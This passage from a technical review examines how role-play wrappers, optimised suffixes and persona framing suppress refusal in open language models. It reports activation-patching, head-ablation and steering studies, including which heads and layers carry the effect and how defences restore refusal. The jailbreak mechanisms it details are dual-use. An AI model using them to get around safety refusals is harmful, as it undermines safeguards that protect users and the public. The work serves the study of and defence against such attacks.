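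All of these findings depend on labels that may be wrong. Of the 58,496 responses across the four models, 9,302 have labels marked as uncertain, and most of these count as harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated the effects as if every uncertain response, and every one labelled as neither refusal nor harmful compliance, had the least favourable label. Adding a scenario to a closing block would still raise compliance by at least 9.9 points, and adding a closing block to a scenario would raise it by at least 17.9. But the extra effect of combining them could be anywhere from −10.2 to 64.4 points. These extremes would occur only if all the errors pushed the estimate in the same direction, so the interaction is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

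Harmful compliance can also differ when refusal rates are nearly the same. Models refused 23.6% of requests with persona and scenario and 23.7% with scenario and closing block, but harmful compliance was 15 points higher with the second combination. Once a model has stopped refusing, a closing block that specifies a task and a format may help it produce something usable. If so, part of the closing block's effect on harmful compliance is unrelated to whether the model recognises harm.

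The small average effect of adding a persona to a plain request applies only to the four personas tested, all professionals. Qin, Lian and colleagues found in *Knowing-but-Doing* that benign personas made models safer while malicious ones increased unsafe compliance. An average over different kinds of persona could therefore be close to zero even if each had a large effect.

### Restoring refusal by editing the states

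The scores show where the difference between harmful and benign prompts fades, but testing whether the fading matters requires an intervention. In their *repair* experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues added the lost difference, $\mathbf{r}-\boldsymbol{\delta}$, to the states of wrapped harmful prompts at the assistant-start tokens, one layer at a time. In the two-number example, the lost difference is (4, 0) − (1, 2) = (3, −2). Adding it to the wrapped harmful average of (3, 4) gives (6, 2), which differs from the wrapped benign average by (4, 0), as in the plain prompts.

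At the best settings, Llama went back to refusing every request under all wrappers on both benchmarks. The lowest refusal rates were 71% for Qwen2.5 and 76% for Gemma. Removing the direction of $\mathbf{r}$ from plain harmful prompts eliminated up to 96.8% of refusals. The edits worked best in layers 10–12 of 32 in Llama, 13–18 of 28 in Qwen2.5 and 17–28 of 42 in Gemma, counting from zero. Qwen3 was less consistent. On AdvBench, repair raised its refusal rate by about 100 percentage points under two wrappers but by only 0.2 under a third.

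These figures show the most that the edits can do, because the team chose the best layer and strength on the same requests it had used to compute the directions. The best settings added 1.5 to 3 times the measured difference. Arditi and colleagues showed that a strong enough push along a refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests too, so restoring refusal does not prove that the wrapper had worked by removing this signal. An edit can also act through a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes "dormant" directions, which can steer a model's output even though the two prompts being compared do not differ along them. Directions computed from real differences between prompts are less prone to this problem, but adding three times the measured difference brings some of it back.

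In a stricter test in the August version, the researchers chose the layer and strength of an edit on one half of the requests and tested it on the other half. To build the edit, they compared the complete wrapper with a version that kept the persona, task and rules but dropped the scenario and put the request last. They measured how the difference between the model's states for harmful and benign requests changed between the two versions, then subtracted that change from the states for the test half. Refusal rose from 0.6% to 78.6%. A similar edit for the scenario raised it from 44.1% to 81.2%, while random directions of the same length changed it by at most 1.2 percentage points.

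Moving the same edits to the last five tokens of the request reduced the gain in refusal from 75.1 to 1.8 points for the complete wrapper, and from 35.4 to 2.9 for the scenario. The two edits overlapped. Their shared part produced nearly all of the gain and lay mostly along the direction that separates refused harmful requests from benign ones in plain prompts. So in these tests, different parts of a wrapper mostly weakened the ordinary refusal signal.

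In the October version, the team edited the states for each part of the wrapper separately. For the scenario, they moved the assistant-start states of prompts with both a scenario and a closing block towards the average for prompts with only the closing block. They did this for two wrappers, at two layers each, and applied the same edit to benign requests.

| Model | Change in harmful compliance | Change in refusal of benign requests |
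|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 points | +33.5 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 points | +87.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 points | +13.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 points | +0.3 points |

The edit made Gemma refuse almost everything, so the large fall in harmful compliance is weak evidence about how the model treats harm in particular. Llama's average combines very different results from two layers. At layer 13, the edit cut harmful compliance by 91 and 71 points under the two wrappers, but refusal of benign requests rose by about 66 points under both. At layer 12, harmful compliance fell by 31 and 25 points, and benign refusal rose by only 1.2 and 0.4. The layer-12 effect is smaller, but it is better evidence that the scenario weakens something specific to harmful requests.

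Even the benign comparison is hard to interpret, because the judge labelled 39.7% of Llama's answers to the wrapped benign requests as harmful before any edit. The wrapper may have led the model to produce unsafe material that nobody asked for, or the style of the text may have affected the judge's labels. If the wrapper did lead to unsafe answers, some of the extra refusals would be reasonable.

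### Three heads in layer 15

Editing the whole state cannot show which components produced it, so Chowdhury and colleagues used activation patching on single heads, groups of heads and MLPs in Llama-3.1-8B, with one wrapper and AdvBench requests. To test the scenario's effect, they ran each request with only the closing block and saved a component's output. They then added the scenario, ran the request again and replaced the component's new output with the saved one. If harmful compliance fell, the scenario's effect on that component had contributed to the compliance.

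A search for influential heads on 32 pairs of requests selected heads 4, 5 and 7 in layer 15. Replacing the outputs of all three reduced harmful compliance by 81.2 points on those pairs. On 258 reserved pairs, the same replacement reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6) and raised refusal by 62.8 points. Some drop in the effect is normal, because a search picks out heads that happen to do well on the requests it uses. The reserved pairs were also not entirely new, since 230 of them had appeared in earlier analyses, though not in the selection of these heads.

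The table shows changes in harmful compliance on the reserved pairs. "Remove the scenario's effect" means inserting outputs from the prompt without the scenario into the prompt with it, and "add" means the reverse.

| Component replaced | Remove the scenario's effect | Add the scenario's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 4, 5 and 7 in layer 15 | −56.2 | +20.5 |
| All attention in layer 15 | −37.2 | +10.9 |
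| MLP in layer 13 | −23.3 | +7.0 |
| Three random heads in layer 15, first group | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Three random heads in layer 15, second group | +16.3 | −0.8 |

The random groups show that the effect depends on which three heads are replaced. Replacing another random group, which included head 7, cut harmful compliance by 37.2 points, about two thirds of the effect of the selected three. Head 7 was also the most influential single head in the search, so it probably accounts for much of the reduction. But layer 15 has 32 heads, which make 4,960 possible groups of three. The two random groups without head 7 are too few to show how unusual a reduction of 56.2 points is, particularly when replacing one of them raised harmful compliance by 16.3 points.

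Replacing all 32 heads had less effect than replacing the selected three. Some of the other heads must therefore support refusal when the scenario is present, so replacing them cancels part of the gain. Measuring only the total effect of the layer would hide this, just as averaging attention over heads can hide opposite changes.

Replacing the heads' outputs raised refusal of benign requests by at most 0.4 points, so the large increases in the previous table come from editing whole states, not from the heads. This small increase doesn't make head replacement a promising defence. If each benign prompt received outputs from its own benign run, as the matched design suggests, the model was not about to refuse, and the replacement had no refusal to carry over. The wrapper by itself also makes most benign answers unhelpful, as the judge found only 14.3% of them useful before the edit.

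Different components mattered for the closing block. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 10 reduced harmful compliance by 33.3 points, and replacing heads 4, 13 and 22 in layer 12 reduced it by 29.5. An MLP can only transform the information that earlier heads have brought from the request to the assistant-start tokens, so the reversal also involves processing that happens after heads read from the prompt.

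### Why the reverse transfers are weaker

Adding the scenario's effect to a prompt without a scenario raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points, less than removing the effect lowered it, so the three heads do not work like a switch. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the two directions often differ. Suppose either of two components, A or B, is enough to trigger a refusal, and the wrapper has suppressed both. Restoring A brings the refusal back, but suppressing A in a plain prompt changes nothing because B still triggers the refusal. If the model needs both components to refuse, restoring only one has no effect, while suppressing one in a plain prompt stops the refusal.

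Without a persona, the results resemble the first case, with several routes to refusal. With a persona in both prompts, they look more like the second. In that setting, replacing all the attention output in layer 15 removed only 8.5 points of harmful compliance, while the reverse transfer added 24.4. The persona apparently makes refusal depend on more conditions being met at once. Real components are not all-or-nothing, so the two cases are only rough analogies, but they show that no single number measures a head's contribution to refusal.

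### Influence without an identified pathway

Chowdhury and colleagues claim that these components influence refusal, but they don't claim to have found the route. Replacing a component's output changes everything that later layers compute from it, so it doesn't isolate one route. For that, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend *path patching*, which lets the change reach only one chosen component. Chowdhury and colleagues ran a related test on the closing block, replacing the output of the layer-10 MLP while holding the three layer-12 heads at their original outputs. If the MLP acted through those heads, holding them fixed should have weakened its effect, but harmful compliance fell by 40.6 points whether or not they were held fixed.

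A similar test for the scenario heads was just as inconclusive. Holding the layer-15 MLP fixed reduced the heads' effect from 40.6 to 28.1 points, but holding the layer-16 MLP fixed as a control reduced it by the same amount. Each of these tests used only 32 requests. The results don't support the proposed routes, but they also don't show that the components act independently.

It is also unclear what the three scenario heads respond to. The team wrote two kinds of instruction, each in three wordings, and put them in the same place in the wrapper. Llama refused every request under one kind and gave harmful answers to 53% to 81% under the other. Transferring the heads' outputs from the first kind to the second reduced harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points. This drop may reflect the kind of instruction, but at least part of what the heads carry depends on the exact words, because transfers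 between different wordings of the same kind also changed compliance, by −12.5 points in one case and +25.0 in another.

The interventions also don't prove that safety-relay attenuation causes the answers. The scores in the second table come from the last quarter of the layers, while the influential components in Llama are in layers 10 to 15. In the search for the scenario's effect, replacing attention outputs in layers 27 and 28 changed harmful compliance by at most 2.3 points, compared with 35.9 in layer 15. The reduced difference in the late layers therefore looks more like a result of an earlier change than the point where the refusal is reversed.

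### Where a head looks and what it copies

Replacing the outputs of the three heads changes the combined effect of where each head attends and what it copies, so the result can't by itself confirm the attention explanation. Suppose that in a prompt without a scenario, a head gives the request 40% of its attention and the harm-related content it copies from there has strength 1, for an output of 0.4. The output would fall to 0.1 if the scenario reduced the head's attention to 10%, but also if attention stayed at 40% and the strength of the content fell to 0.25. Restoring the original 0.4 would bring back the refusal in both cases, although only the first involves a loss of attention.

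The high scores at the request make a complete loss of content unlikely. They don't rule out the second case, because they describe the average state of the request's tokens in the late layers, whereas a head in layer 15 reads particular features from particular tokens. The head may also copy something from the scenario that works against refusal, which would change the output even if the request's content and share of attention stayed the same.

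The closing block leaves the states of the request's tokens unchanged, so what the layer-12 heads copy directly from those tokens can change only if the heads' attention to them changes. This doesn't establish starvation, because the same heads can also read from the closing block, and its content could account for the effect of replacing their outputs. Separating the two explanations would require changing either a head's attention weights or the content it reads while holding the other fixed.

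Evidence from a different kind of model suggests that a jailbreak can reverse a refusal without acting on attention. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention heads and instead carries information through the text in a running state. It still has a refusal direction like that of a transformer, and one simple jailbreak that was not role-play succeeded on 98% of harmful requests. That result can't depend on attention weights, but a similar failure is still possible because a running state can also lose information as text accumulates.

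## Which attention heads carry the effect?

Replacing the outputs of three heads in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B restored many of the refusals that one role-play wrapper had reversed. An average over all 1,024 heads could miss a change in so few, especially if other heads change in the opposite direction. Yin, Han and Li examined 416 heads in Llama-3-8B and found 21 whose support for refusal fell under attack and 17 whose support rose. The attack text moved the typical head in these groups by about 1.5 standard deviations, down or up. If all 38 heads moved by that amount and the others stayed still, the average over the 416 would change by only

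$$
\frac{17\times 1.5-21\times 1.5}{416}\approx-0.014
$$

standard deviations. To find such heads, researchers have to score each one separately, and the score has to reflect what the head writes as well as where it attends.

### Scoring a single head

Each layer adds the outputs of its heads to the residual stream, so part of the refusal signal is a sum of contributions from individual heads. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, use the simplest measure of these contributions. They take a head's output $\mathbf{O}_h$ at the last token of a harmful prompt and compute how far it extends along the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$:

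$$
s_h=\frac{|\mathbf{O}_h\cdot\mathbf{r}|}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}.
$$

Suppose a state has two numbers and the refusal direction is (1, 0). A head that writes (0.6, 2) scores 0.6, because the second number doesn't affect the refusal signal. A head that writes (−0.6, 0) weakens the signal but also scores 0.6, because the formula ignores the sign. A head with a high score therefore has a large effect on the refusal signal, but may either strengthen or weaken it.

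This score counts only what a head writes directly along the refusal direction. A head in layer 2 may matter because heads in layer 10 read its output and turn it into a refusal signal. To include such heads, Yin, Han and Li trace the refusal direction backwards through the model. For any linear step $\mathbf{y}=W\mathbf{x}$,

$$
\langle \mathbf{y},\mathbf{r}\rangle=\langle \mathbf{x},W^{\top}\mathbf{r}\rangle ,
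$$

so $W^{\top}\mathbf{r}$ is the feature of the input that the step turns into refusal. They start from the refusal direction in a middle layer (12 in Llama-3-8B, 14 in Llama-2-7B), apply this rule to the value-output part of every head, add up the results and repeat the process for the layer below. Each head ends up with a direction of its own, and its score is how far its output extends along that direction.

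Yin, Han and Li acknowledge that the procedure leaves out MLPs and normalisation. As published, it also passes the direction through the heads of every layer and has no term for the direct path, where an early head's output stays in the residual stream until the middle layers. The procedure misses more routes the further back it goes, so the scores are least certain for the earliest heads.

The two methods find important heads in different places, even in the same model. In Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues found them mostly in the middle to upper layers, and certain heads in layers 12 and 16 ranked near the top for all 50 prompts. Yin, Han and Li found that most of the heads that attacks suppress are in layers 0 to 3, but they did not examine any layer above 14. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) also places refusal heads mainly in the lower layers, although it studied reasoning models and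 looked for heads that attend to an empty reasoning section. These results are compatible, because the heads that write the final signal may differ from the heads that supply the information for it. Still, which heads are listed as "refusal heads" depends heavily on the method used to find them.

The list of heads may also depend on the attack. Huang and colleagues added up the scores of the eight highest-scoring heads for each prompt and found lower totals for jailbreak prompts than for the plain requests. Different attacks weakened different heads, and one kind of attack raised the score of a head in layer 16 but reduced the score of a head in layer 12 to nearly zero.

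### Heads that attacks suppress or strengthen

Yin, Han and Li compared harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and attack versions of those same requests, which the model answered. From about 10,000 attack attempts, they got 378 usable pairs for Llama-2-7B (3.8%) and 176 for Llama-3-8B (1.8%). They recorded every head's score at the end of the instruction.

They then estimated how a head's scores were distributed in each set and measured the overlap between pairs of distributions,

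$$
\text{OVL}=\int \min\bigl(p_1(x),p_2(x)\bigr)\,dx .
$$

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose a head's scores are low for 70% of harmless prompts, medium for 20% and high for 10%, while the corresponding figures for harmful prompts are 10%, 30% and 60%. Adding the smaller percentage from each range gives 10% + 20% + 10% = 40%, an overlap of 0.4.

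Yin, Han and Li counted a head as responding to harm if the overlap between its scores on harmful and harmless prompts was below 0.5. They then compared its scores on plain harmful prompts with those on attacked ones. If the overlap between these two sets of scores was above 0.5, they treated the head as stable under attack. They called the remaining heads "adversarially compromised" if the attack lowered their average score and "safety-aligned" if it raised it.

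| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
| Respond to harm, stable under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Suppressed under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Strengthened under attack | 17 | 19 |

More than 60% of the suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3, while the strengthened heads are mainly in layers 5 to 12. Llama-3-70B had the same pattern, though it was tested on only 40 pairs of prompts. In Llama-3-8B, about two thirds of the heads that respond to harm were stable under successful attacks, which fits the evidence that some jailbreaks leave the model's recognition of harm partly intact.

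The group sizes depend on the threshold, so the figure of about twenty is partly a product of the method. With a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.5, Llama-3-8B has 7 suppressed and 8 strengthened heads, and with 0.6 it has 45 and 51.

Yin, Han and Li also found that suppressing a few of the early heads was enough to make the models answer requests they normally refuse, while interfering with random heads rarely had this effect. The researchers do not claim that real attacks work only in this way. To show that an attack works through these heads, one would have to restore their normal activity during the attack and see the refusal return. Chowdhury and colleagues ran this kind of test on the layer-15 heads.

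The strengthened heads supply part of the harm-related activity that survives an attack. The attacks reduced the average activity of heads in the middle layers to 72% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama-3-8B and 56% in Llama-2-7B. Suppressing the strengthened heads then lowered the remaining activity by 14% and 18%, respectively, so most of it has other sources. "Robust" here means that much of the signal survives an attack.

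The sample pools machine-optimised suffixes, prompts in ordinary language, long series of example exchanges and reworded requests, without separate results for wrappers. It also includes only successful attacks, and the same heads might be just as suppressed when an attack fails, much as Gautam and colleagues found that wrappers drew attention away from the request equally whether the model complied or refused.

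### What the attack text contributes

To find out why the two groups of heads react differently, Yin, Han and Li divided each head's score among the tokens of the prompt. The contribution of token $k$ is

$$
z_k=A_{nk}\,\frac{\langle\mathbf{v}_k,\mathbf{r}_h\rangle-\mu}{\sigma},
$$

where $A_{nk}$ is the head's attention to the token from the end of the instruction, $\mathbf{v}_k$ is the value vector it reads there, and $\mathbf{r}_h$ is the head's own refusal direction. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from harmless prompts, so a head whose contributions add up to zero behaves as it does on an average harmless prompt.

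The request's own tokens had median contributions within 0.15 of zero in both groups. The attack text contributed about −1.5 in the suppressed heads and +1.5 in the strengthened ones, so the groups differ in their response to the attack text rather than to the harmful words.

The negative figure is a problem for a simple version of the attention explanation. If a head merely stopped attending to the request, it would attend only to neutral text, and its score should fall to about zero. The attack text instead pushed the suppressed heads' scores well below zero, as if the heads copied something from it that counts against refusal. But a long passage of any kind might also lower these scores. The harmless prompts don't test this, because they came from Alpaca, a collection of mostly short instructions. Only a comparison with neutral text as long as the attack could rule it out.

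The request's near-zero contribution is also ambiguous. The heads may have barely attended to the request, as the attention explanation predicts, or they may have attended to it but picked up no information that distinguished it from a harmless instruction. The formula multiplies attention by content, so the result alone cannot separate these cases.

The attack text makes the strengthened heads more active, and Yin, Han and Li interpret this activity as a lasting representation of harmful meaning. The heads might instead be responding only to language typical of jailbreaks. A test with harmless requests inside the same text would show whether they are.

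### A detector that reads the surviving signal

Yin, Han and Li used the surviving activity to build a detector that checks a prompt before the model answers. It measures activity in many components of the model, keeps the components whose activity best separates harmful from harmless prompts, and averages the highest readings. If the average exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the prompt. This takes only one pass through the model and doesn't require training it, but the researchers tuned the threshold and the number of readings for each model.

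The detector was tested on ten sets of prompts using the macro-F1 score, which gives harmful and harmless prompts equal weight and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On Llama-3-8B it averaged 0.888, just above the 0.880 of WildGuard, the best of the dedicated safety classifiers tested. On six other models it averaged between 0.752 and 0.860. On WildJailbreak, the test set most relevant to wrappers, it scored between 0.837 and 0.943, compared with 0.978 for WildGuard.

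This performance doesn't depend on a few heads. The version for Llama-3-8B averages 875 of 1,055 candidate readings, and the one for Gemma-2-9B averages 577 of 635. Information that a prompt is harmful therefore seems to be spread widely through these models, even if the decision to refuse depends on far fewer components.

In one role-play prompt that asked for a copyrighted film script, the words of the request raised the detector's score in all three models examined, while the words of the scenario sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. However, a detector can score well just by recognising jailbreak language if the test set's harmless prompts contain none. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous also cause many false alarms. The Llama-3-8B version of the detector wrongly flagged 58% of about a thousand such prompts, while the model itself refused 67%.

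### Adjusting heads and removing them

Gautam and colleagues tested whether changing attention heads could make wrapped requests fail. They first tried mild changes, either adding a bias to a head's attention scores or multiplying its output by 0.5, 1.5 or 2. These changes had weak and inconsistent effects on compliance, even in heads that a separate search had identified as important.

Removing the heads' outputs worked much better. The researchers selected heads on one set of prompts and tested the removal on another, where the compliance rate was 74% without intervention. Compliance fell most when they removed heads they had first screened by the change in the size of each head's output. The models' responses to harmless instructions, with or without a benign wrapper, stayed close to normal.

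Removing many heads can damage a model in ways that resemble caution. When Huang and colleagues removed 200 heads from Qwen-7B, 46% of its responses to harmful requests were vague or confused, often with a statement that it did not understand the question. Such damage is a less likely explanation for the result of Gautam and colleagues because behaviour on harmless prompts stayed normal, though they still describe their intervention as coarse.

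A refusal threshold could explain why removal worked where mild changes did not. Suppose the model refuses when its refusal signal is above 0.5, and under a wrapper certain heads lower that signal from 0.6 to 0.1. Halving these heads' output raises the signal to only 0.35, so the model still answers. Removing their output entirely restores the signal to 0.6, and the model refuses. Mild changes to heads that cause compliance can therefore fail to restore refusal.

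Removing these heads made the models comply less, so the heads were contributing to the wrapper's effect. Unlike the early heads of Yin, Han and Li, which normally support refusal, they are closer to the refusal-suppression heads that Yin, Leong and colleagues found in reasoning models, or to heads that favour continuing a text over refusing. A wrapper may therefore act in two ways, by weakening heads that support refusal and by activating heads that oppose it, and the attention explanation covers only the first.

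A similar effect appears with an ordinary question format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that telling a model to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge with a single letter suppressed refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing ten heads that promote the answer letter lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65, while removing ten random heads from the same layers left it near 0.77. Choosing random heads from the same layers is a stricter control than choosing them from the whole model, because changes in different layers can have very different effects. The drop is specific to those heads but modest, so other components must also promote the letter.

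### How optimised suffixes take over the last tokens

The most complete account of how a jailbreak works through attention concerns machine-optimised suffixes. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) took 1,000 successful attacks, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, and blocked one later part of the text at a time from attending to the suffix. When they blocked the template tokens just before the answer, nearly every attack failed. Blocking other parts, such as the opening words of the answer, stopped only some of the attacks.

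The failure is unsurprising, because template tokens that cannot attend to the suffix are left with something close to the plain request. It is more informative that the other paths mattered so little. Ben-Tov and colleagues also copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same requests, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Most of the suffix's effect therefore passes through these few template tokens.

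They also measured how much of the attention output at the last token comes from each part of the prompt. If $\mathbf{Y}$ is a layer's total attention output there and $\mathbf{Y}_T$ is the portion it copies from text $T$, the *dominance* of $T$ is

$$
D_T=\frac{\langle\mathbf{Y}_T,\mathbf{Y}\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf{Y}\rVert^{2}} .
$$

For example, if the suffix contributes (1.5, 1) and the request contributes (0.5, −1), the total is (2, 0), and their dominance scores are 0.75 and 0.25. The scores for all parts of the prompt add up to 1. Unlike attention share, dominance depends on what the heads copy.

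In the upper half of the layers, the optimised suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, and the request's contribution shrank sharply. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in layer 20. This trend remained among prompts the model had refused. Dominance is therefore related to a suffix's strength, but a model can still refuse a request when the suffix dominates.

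Ben-Tov and colleagues then tested a defence. Of the contributions that the template tokens received from the user's text, they reduced the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. On a set of prompts assembled so that about 60% of the attacks succeeded without the defence, the success rate fell to 9.3% in Gemma-2-2B, 16.3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 23.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

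This defence shrinks the suffix's contribution after the softmax, so the request's attention weight in a treated layer stays as low as the suffix made it. Blocking attention acts before the softmax, so the weight that the suffix loses goes to the rest of the prompt, including the request. Most of the attacks failed under the defence even though it did not restore the request's weight, which suggests that the content added by the suffix did more damage than the attention lost by the request. This is not conclusive, because shrinking the suffix's contribution also makes the request's contribution a larger fraction of the layer's output.

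### Do readable wrappers work the same way?

Ben-Tov and colleagues included one readable jailbreak in their comparison, an insistent instruction to cooperate placed after the request. Its dominance was much lower than that of the optimised suffixes. Readable wrappers probably take over the last tokens less completely, if they do so at all, though a single forceful instruction is a poor proxy for a role-play scene. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave other kinds of attack to future work.

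The position of the added text also matters. The result is most likely to carry over to a closing block, which follows the request as a suffix does. A persona can also act through the request's own tokens, so it could influence the template tokens even if those tokens could not attend to it directly.

Wrappers also differ from gibberish strings because they contain meaningful instructions, similar to those in legitimate prompts. Damping gibberish removes nothing useful, but a defence that weakens whatever the last tokens attend to most could make the model worse at following a long, harmless brief. The two ability tests might not reveal this because they consist mainly of ordinary questions and instructions.

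Readable text can draw attention away from a request. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that long benign reasoning lowers reasoning models' attention to harmful content.

### Why deleting a head can mislead

Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found that redirecting heads' attention can change whether a model refuses even when deleting those heads does not. A wrapper could therefore work by diverting certain heads from the request even if deleting them doesn't have the same effect. This difference has several possible explanations, which affect how much any deletion experiment can prove.

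When some heads are deleted, others may take over their function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied example in which GPT-2 small has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads help the model choose "Mary" over "John". The intact model's preference for the correct name is 2.57, and deleting all three heads lowers it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

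Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring the effect of deleting each head, first in the intact model and then with the main heads already removed. Deleting a backup has little effect in the first case and a large effect in the second, while deleting an irrelevant head has little effect in either. In the GPT-2 example, this comparison separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. A search that deletes heads one at a time can therefore miss both the main heads and their backups.

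If refusal has similar backups, deleting a head that supports it could leave refusal unchanged. A redirected head still writes to the residual stream, but with content from somewhere else, and backups that respond to a missing signal might not respond to a false one. A simpler possibility is that text added to a prompt diverts the backups along with the main heads, because every head can attend to it, whereas deletion affects only the heads a researcher selects. In that case, a change in behaviour after adding text doesn't show that the selected heads were responsible.

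In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) question whether backups switch on. They propose that some components always oppose a stronger one, and oppose it less as its signal weakens, which could look like a backup switching on. They tested this on true-or-false judgments in four models by varying a component's signal in steps. Of the 81 components that depended on that signal, 68 responded almost linearly, as opposing components would, with no sign of a switch. Neither this study nor that of Gong and colleagues examined refusal, so the claim that refusal heads have backups or opposing components remains an inference.

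Their argument also shows why setting an output to zero isn't always a neutral test. Suppose a head's output has strength 5 for harmful requests and 3 for harmless ones. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about harm. Setting the output to 0 moves it far past the harmless value, to a strength that neither kind of request would produce. Zero is neutral for a head whose outputs are 1 and −1, because it is their midpoint. Activation patching avoids this problem because it inserts an output from a real prompt.

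Training also affects how many heads contribute to refusal. Huang and colleagues randomly switched off heads while training models, so that the models could not rely on the same few. Afterwards, the models could lose more heads and still refuse, and they resisted several jailbreaks better. Removing heads could therefore break refusal in one model but have little effect in another that refuses the same requests.

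Role-play can also weaken refusal in a model without attention heads, so heads cannot be the only way it does so. Bosco and Srinivasan tested role-play attacks on one such model, Falcon-Mamba-7B. When they suppressed a direction associated with the persona, 79.5% of the attacks worked. When they instead strengthened the model's refusal direction, 38.0% worked, and when they did both, 17.5% worked.

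## Can a new role or task lower refusal without a loss of attention?

If role-play can weaken refusal without attention heads, a wrapper doesn't have to work by drawing attention away from the request. A rival explanation is that the model attends to the request and reads it correctly, but the surrounding text changes what it treats as its task. On this account, a model that declines a request as a careful assistant will treat it as something to carry out when acting as a character in a story or completing a data file, even though it still recognizes the harm.

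### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

This idea predates most research on the internal workings of refusal. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work, both of which concern training. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these goals into conflict, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying an instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. The second is *mismatched generalisation*. Initial training covers a far wider range of text than safety training, so a model may be able to follow instructions in a form in which it never learned to refuse them. Encodings are the clearest example, but unusual output formats can have the same effect.

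In one control, Wei and colleagues reversed the rules of a jailbreak made up of rules about how to answer, and GPT-4 then gave no restricted answers to any of the test prompts. Dilution probably does not explain the difference, because the reversed version had a similar length and layout. Redirection remains possible, because the two sets of rules might have drawn different amounts of attention, and the researchers could not look inside the closed models they tested. Competing objectives describe a conflict that training creates, and a model could resolve it through attention or in some other way.

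### The Assistant Axis

More recent studies look for the role itself in the model's internal states. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. Each character answered 240 questions under five different instructions. The team kept the responses in which the model really played the part, averaged the internal states over the response tokens, and compared them with the states of the model answering as itself:

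$$
\mathbf{v}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{default assistant}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{roles}} .
$$

This direction, the Assistant Axis, closely matches the main way the characters' states differ from one another, so distance from the default assistant is a large part of how these models represent a role.

Lu and colleagues then tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful persona and a question. The models gave harmful responses to 65.3% to 88.5% of the combinations, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. But many of the questions are harmful only because of the persona. One is about how alternative news sources can gain credibility, which is ordinary unless the model is playing someone who spreads disinformation. The increase therefore doesn't measure how many refusals the personas reversed.

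Pushing the models' states towards the assistant end of the axis greatly reduced harmful responses, but it raised refusals only slightly, and in only some models. Mostly, the models still answered the question, but harmlessly. For example, a model playing an eco-extremist suggested boycotts and complaints to regulators instead of sabotage. A study that counted only refusals would have missed most of this effect.

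The team also tried a gentler edit, *activation capping*, which changes a state only if it has moved too far from the assistant:

$$
\mathbf{h}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{v}\,\min(\langle\mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}\rangle-\tau,\,0).
$$

If $\mathbf{v}$ has length 1 and the limit $\tau$ is 4, a state that extends 6 along the axis doesn't change, and one that extends 1 moves up to 4. At the best settings, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering scores on four tests of ability. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic because it comes from a search over many layers and limits.

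A role's distance from the assistant does not by itself make it harmful. In a separate test, the models first answered an unrelated question in character and then received a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second answer was harmful, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

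### A direction for compliance

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested the effect of a role on refusal more directly. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer fully and directly in some prompts and evasively in others. They took the average difference between the models' resulting internal states at the last prompt token as a "compliant persona" direction. They then added this direction at layer 20 while the models processed 313 harmful requests, and in some runs removed it at a later layer.

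| Edit to the model's states | Llama-3.1-8B refuses | Qwen2.5-7B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Add compliant direction at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Add it, then remove it at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Add it, then remove it at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Add it, then remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

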